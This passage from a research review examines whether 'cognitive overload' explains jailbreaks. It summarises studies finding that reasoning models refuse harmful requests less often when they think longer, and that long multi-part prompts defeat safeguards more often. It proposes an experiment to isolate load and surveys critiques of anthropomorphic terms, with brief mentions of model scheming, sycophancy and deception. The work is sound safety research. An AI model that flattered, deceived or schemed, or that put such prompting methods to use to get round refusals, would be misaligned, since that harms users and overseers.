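Tests of simple recall make it look even less likely that language models have a small memory store. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models a set of standard human memory tests. The models repeated 50 digits in order almost without error, while people typically manage about seven. Reversing 15 digits was much harder, with accuracy ranging from 0 to 83 percent. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models. The models tested in *Simulating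 Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) scored near the maximum on human memory tasks, so the researchers had to add a limited memory module to make a model remember like a person.

de Langis and colleagues also found that the models fell below human norms on tests of control. In one, the model had to respond to a middle letter and ignore those around it. In another, it had to notice that the rule for sorting cards had changed. These are arguably closer to refusal than memory span is, since refusing also means holding back the response that the rest of the prompt invites. But the models' control scores did not rise with their memory scores as people's do, so a model with more memory need not have more restraint.

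In *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue from three tests, including a number-guessing game, that models have no human-like working memory at all. Their disagreement with Gong is partly about definitions. In a guessing game, the player who picks the secret number has to remember it without writing it down, whereas in N-back every letter stays in the text the model can read. A model could fail the guessing game completely and still show human-like interference on N-back.

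Interference could keep part of the overload explanation, but it would change what the explanation predicts. The amount of work in a prompt would matter less than how strongly its other content competes with whatever the refusal depends on, so two equally difficult tasks could have very different effects on refusal. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in their analogy problems, where accuracy fell from 52.3 to 21.0 percent when the surrounding examples suggested a rival rule, even though the number of examples stayed the same.

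### Where refusal arises and fades

None of this work measured refusal. The closest evidence comes from studies of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If overload makes a safety check fail, those steps might show when the failure happens.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model reason about each request five times, and sampled five answers from each piece of reasoning. Answers varied much less when the reasoning was held fixed, so whether a model would refuse was not settled before it began reasoning.

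They then took requests for which the reasoning made the most difference and had two of the models restart from successive points in that reasoning. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled whether the model would refuse. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. When the first sentence settles the outcome, the load of a long chain of reasoning cannot have caused the safety check to fail, because the model has not yet produced that chain. The load of processing the prompt could still contribute.

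Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal activity and applied it throughout the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop.

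The safety check did not weaken as the thinking went on, although it should have if hard thinking was gradually crowding it out. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention operations that worked against refusal. Disabling about 3 percent of the operations brought the share of harmful answers below 10 percent without making the prompt easier. As in Gong's experiment, the relevant information was present but did not reach the output. The resemblance is suggestive at most, since nobody has shown that the same process is responsible.

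One of their results does fit an overload account. When they cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. But cutting the reasoning short removes particular content as well as reducing the amount of work, and either change could explain the result.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised the share of harmful answers in all four, from 7.6 to 23.1 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 15.4 to 22.9 percent in the smallest. So the models refused less when they reasoned more, and having more parameters did not prevent this.

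The researchers also trained eight models on worked mathematics solutions of similar length but different style. In that experiment, at least, the kind of reasoning mattered more than its length. Training on solutions that took shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, made all eight models more likely to give harmful answers. Training on solutions without those shortcuts made five of them less likely to do so.

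Yan and colleagues propose that reasoning and safety compete for "overlapping neural resources". Their evidence is that training on mathematics changes the parts of a network that support refusal more than it changes comparable parts. The idea resembles Xu's shared capacity, but this competition occurs during training, whereas Xu's overload is supposed to occur within a single prompt.

The most direct comparison of load and refusal is in a study on defeating safeguards, *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025). It reports that two reasoning models refused long, multi-part prompts less often than short ones. Prompt length, the number of goals and the amount of redundant context all changed together, so the result cannot show that load was responsible.

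### An experiment that would isolate load

A better test would vary only the difficulty of a harmless second task. Each harmful request would be paired with an easy version of that task, a hard version, or neutral text containing no task. The request's wording and language and the length of the prompt would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues' second tasks could be a starting point, since they don't change the main question.

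The model would need to be able to refuse the harmful request and still complete the second task, which Xu's conflicting task did not allow. Researchers would need to measure refusal and accuracy on the second task in the same answers, and judge refusal by the content of those answers. Running the same prompts with harmless requests would show whether the harder task makes the model refuse more often in general or just write worse answers.

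The possible results point to different explanations:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and refusal both fall as the second task gets harder | The task and the safety check share a limited capacity |
| Accuracy falls but refusal does not | Load is real but does not reach refusal |
| Refusal falls equally with easy and hard tasks | The extra instruction or the unfamiliar format matters, not the load |
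| Refusal depends on the content of the second task more than on its difficulty | Interference |

A steady refusal rate would mean little unless the hard task had lowered accuracy, and on the strongest models that may take a very hard task. It would also mean little for requests that a model always refuses, because a slightly weaker tendency to refuse would not show. Borderline requests, like some of those in Yamaguchi and colleagues' set, would allow the refusal rate to rise or fall. Reasoning models usually reason for longer on harder tasks, so the difficulty of the task would have to be separated from the amount of text the model writes before it answers. To do this, researchers would have to record the length of the reasoning and ideally repeat the test with thinking switched off.

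## Criticism of explaining jailbreaks in human terms

If a model refused less often as a harmless second task got harder, many researchers would call that overload. The word comes from the study of people, and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether such words help or mislead them.

### Psychological terms in later jailbreak papers

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that their prompts target the "cognitive structure and processes" of language models. Later papers have borrowed more from psychology. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (2024) applies cognitive load theory to models by name and predicts that they may become "disoriented" under heavy load. *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* (2025) treats cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgment, as weaknesses of models. *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) attributes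 "latent psychological vulnerabilities" in models to the human writing in their training data. In *StructBreak* (2026), Luo, Liu and colleagues coin "Structural Cognitive Overload" for a weakness in models that process images as well as text.

The papers use similar terms, but their claims are less alike. Luo and colleagues describe the overload they study as a byproduct of "contention between deep reasoning and safety alignment", which sounds more like competing objectives than a full working memory. Inherited vulnerabilities don't require a limit on capacity.

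The vocabulary of cognitive load has also spread beyond jailbreaks. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) compares human working memory to a model's "attention budget" to design systems in which several models share a task. The paper openly presents the comparison as an analogy and sets out to test it.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions have become. They adapted AnthroScore, an automated measure that Cheng and other colleagues published in 2024. It hides the name of the technology in a sentence, for instance "the model", and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

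A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

If "he" and "she" together are twice as likely as "it", the score is log 2. A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if its score is above zero, and an abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence.

Ibrahim and Cheng scored 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model for anthropomorphic language. The share with at least one anthropomorphic sentence rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among abstracts about language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent. In an older collection of computational linguistics abstracts, the share rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022, and papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates.

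The recent rise is modest, and the score measures researchers' wording rather than their beliefs. A researcher who writes that a model "struggles" may mean only that it performs badly. The score would also miss "cognitive overload" in a sentence that doesn't mention a model. Ibrahim and Cheng treat the wording as the visible part of researchers' broader assumptions about what kind of thing a model is.

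Ibrahim and Cheng argue that thinking of models in human terms can narrow the search for remedies. For example, researchers who think of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree too readily, as a human failing may try prompts about independence or self-assertion. Researchers who think of a deceptive model as playing a role rather than intending to deceive have reason to examine the training data and the effects of later training. Ibrahim and Cheng support their argument with examples, but they do not measure whether psychological language changes which remedies researchers try. They also credit human analogies with advances, including prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, and want researchers to use these analogies alongside other approaches.

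### Older warnings about human terms

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a harsher case in a 1985 talk to philosophers, *On anthropomorphism in science*. He described watching a film of an amoeba dividing in two. When the halves finally separated, a hundred scientists in the audience sighed with relief, as if the blobs had wanted to get free. He argued that any analogy between a person and a thing is "always negligible in comparison to the differences", and that people who adopt human terms cannot control which human associations come with them.

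Dijkstra's "always" is too strong. He was thinking of programs that people write and can reason about as formal objects. A language model learns from human writing, which gives it at least one reason to resemble people that those programs lacked. But his point about associations does not depend on the word "always".

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. In a passage quoted in the online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he writes that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He recommends calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher can still persuade anyone that it does some part of understanding.

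Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is more tolerant. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he sees no harm in saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, because nobody then treats the watch as if it had a mind. He considers such language riskier for language models, which behave much like people but work very differently. Some readers took him to be saying that models are only word predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replies that he was asking when a word is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. He argues that a word such as "belief" needs fewer caveats as a system gains abilities, for example when it can see, use tools or act through a robot, and revise its answers based on what it finds.

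Freire, Nahon and colleagues take a similar position in their overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026). They accept psychological terms as shorthand if writers make the scope explicit and distinguish comparisons of functions from claims about underlying capacities. They also show that neutral replacements are hard to find. Critics of "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, have proposed "confabulation", "bullshit" and "mirage", but each has its own associations.

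None of these critics appears to discuss Xu's paper by name, but their general arguments lead to three objections to it. How serious each objection is depends on whether the analogy is a source of ideas, a claim about a shared limited resource, or a claim that models and people fail through the same mechanism.

### A name that passes for an explanation

McDermott's test replaces the suggestive word "overload" with a meaningless label, such as G0034. Under this test, the explanation is that a complex prompt puts a model into state G0034, and a model in state G0034 fails to refuse. This adds little to the observation that complex prompts sometimes stop refusals, which is what needed explaining. "Overload" seems to add more because readers know what it is like to lose track of a conversation while driving, and they fill in the rest from experience.

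The theory may also seem to fit models well because psychologists had already borrowed terms from computing. *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) describes borrowing in both directions. AI researchers took "attention" from psychology and gave it a different technical meaning, while researchers on the brain and mind took "capacity" and "information processing" from information theory and computer science. A description of working memory as a store with limited capacity for information therefore already sounds like a description of a computer.

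The best reply is that an analogy can be useful by suggesting tests. *Cognitive Overload Attack* predicts that performance will fall as load increases, but that prediction would still be testable under a plainer name. Gong's N-back experiment is a better example because it took its test from human psychology. Its results favored interference over a full memory store, which was evidence against the most obvious version of the analogy.

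The analogy can still be a source of ideas even if the term "cognitive load" explains nothing. The claim of a shared mechanism is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because readers can easily mistake associations from human experience for evidence. The claim about a shared resource is incomplete because Xu and colleagues do not say what the resource is.

### Failure as the only sign of load

Dijkstra tells a mock history of physics in which people say stones fall because they want to reach the center of the earth, and heavier stones are heavier because they are more eager. When Galileo finds that heavier stones fall no faster, people keep the explanation by adding that heavier stones are also lazier.

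The overload explanation is hard to disprove because it can fit opposite results. The conflicting task hardly affected Llama-2-7B, and a defender could say that the task did not overload the model. If the model had largely stopped refusing harmful requests, the same defender could have said that the task overloaded it. Psychologists had the same argument about Sweller's cognitive load theory.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) find a related problem in safety research claiming that models "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were impressed by the apes' signing until Herb Terrace systematically recorded his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting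 the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state a theory and test it against a more mundane explanation. In one experiment they discuss, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which may show only that models tend to follow instructions. The same could be true of Xu's conflicting task, and researchers have to rule that out experimentally before cognitive overload adds anything to the explanation.

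The objection that the explanation is circular has a strong reply, because researchers can measure load independently, as Gupta and colleagues did with their load score. The circularity is therefore a fault in the 2023 argument, not in the idea itself. Floridi and Nobre give an encouraging precedent in "horsepower". James Watt measured how much work draft horses did and defined a unit from it. People now use the word without supposing that engines work like horses, probably partly because it had a number attached.

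Load in language models doesn't yet have such a unit, and the existing measures come from reasoning problems, not refusals. The circularity objection therefore still weakens the case Xu's paper makes for the shared-resource claim, although an experiment could fix this. The shared-mechanism claim has the same problem because it also assumes that some limit has been exceeded. The objection doesn't affect the theory's use as a source of ideas, since that doesn't require the theory to explain anything.

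### Causes hidden in the training data

Calling a model overloaded implies that it could have refused an easier version of the prompt. But if safety training never taught the model to refuse in some language, there may have been no working safety check to overload. Freire and colleagues report a similar complaint about the word "hallucination", which can suggest that a model knows the truth and is only momentarily erratic, and so distract from the need for better design.

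Ibrahim and Cheng's argument about remedies fits this case. The two defences that Xu and colleagues modelled on managing cognitive load changed only the prompt, whereas Wei and colleagues recommended changes to training. The framing may not fully explain this difference. Outsiders could not retrain ChatGPT, the model that mattered most, so changing the prompt was the practical option. But the other ten models were downloadable, and Xu and colleagues did not test further safety training on any of them.

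A defender can answer that a claim about limited resources describes how a system functions and need not imply a mind. People call a bridge or a power line overloaded without attributing thoughts to it. Summerfield and colleagues accept that describing models by how they function, even in terms of human mental states, can be reasonable, though they think researchers in many studies claim more than their findings justify.

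A functional account of overload can also include the effects of training. A refusal that a model has learned thoroughly might need little of the shared resource, so barely learned refusals might be the first to fail under load. This account is coherent but harder to test, because a defender could attribute any failure to either overload or weak training. An experiment would have to vary load and training separately.

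Unlike the other two objections, this one also weakens the analogy as a source of ideas. Even researchers who don't take the analogy literally may focus on the prompt and neglect the training data. Defenders can keep the shared-resource claim by treating training as a second cause, but the shared-mechanism claim loses some of its best evidence because failures in languages neglected in training would not be cases of overload.

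### The opposite mistake

Critics can also rely too much on human standards. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, since something else may have interfered, as nerves do for a well-prepared student. They also warn against dismissing what a model does as not genuine because people do it differently.

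One of their examples concerns sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. People did better than language models in the original comparison, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf write mainly about abilities, but the same caution should apply to limits. A model that repeats 50 digits without error does not have a human memory span, yet it could still have a limited resource of another kind. One candidate they describe is the limited amount of computation a model does before it produces each token. Theoretical work shows that many problems with sequential steps need more computation than a single pass allows, and letting the model write out intermediate steps can turn failure into success. Researchers can describe this limit without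 a theory of human memory and confirm it without finding human-like forgetting. Evidence that a model lacks a human memory mechanism is therefore not automatically evidence that it lacks a limited resource.

Human standards can mislead supporters of the overload account too, because a task that looks hard to a person may be easy for a model, or the reverse. Millière and Rathkopf discuss letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. A person can glance back at the alphabet, but a model may have to count positions, which the models in question did unreliably without tools. Switching languages is demanding for many people, but an experiment has to establish whether it is demanding for a model trained on text in dozens of languages.

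They recommend looking inside a model to find the cause of a failure. In small networks trained on a form of arithmetic, for example, researchers found that memorized answers could spoil the results even after the network had learned a general method. But they also warn that researchers can sometimes read information from a network's activity that contributes little to its output. Measures of load could have the same problem, since a load score might closely track a prompt's difficulty but have no effect on whether the model refuses. To test this, researchers would have to change the activity behind the score without changing the prompt, and see whether the model refuses more or less often.
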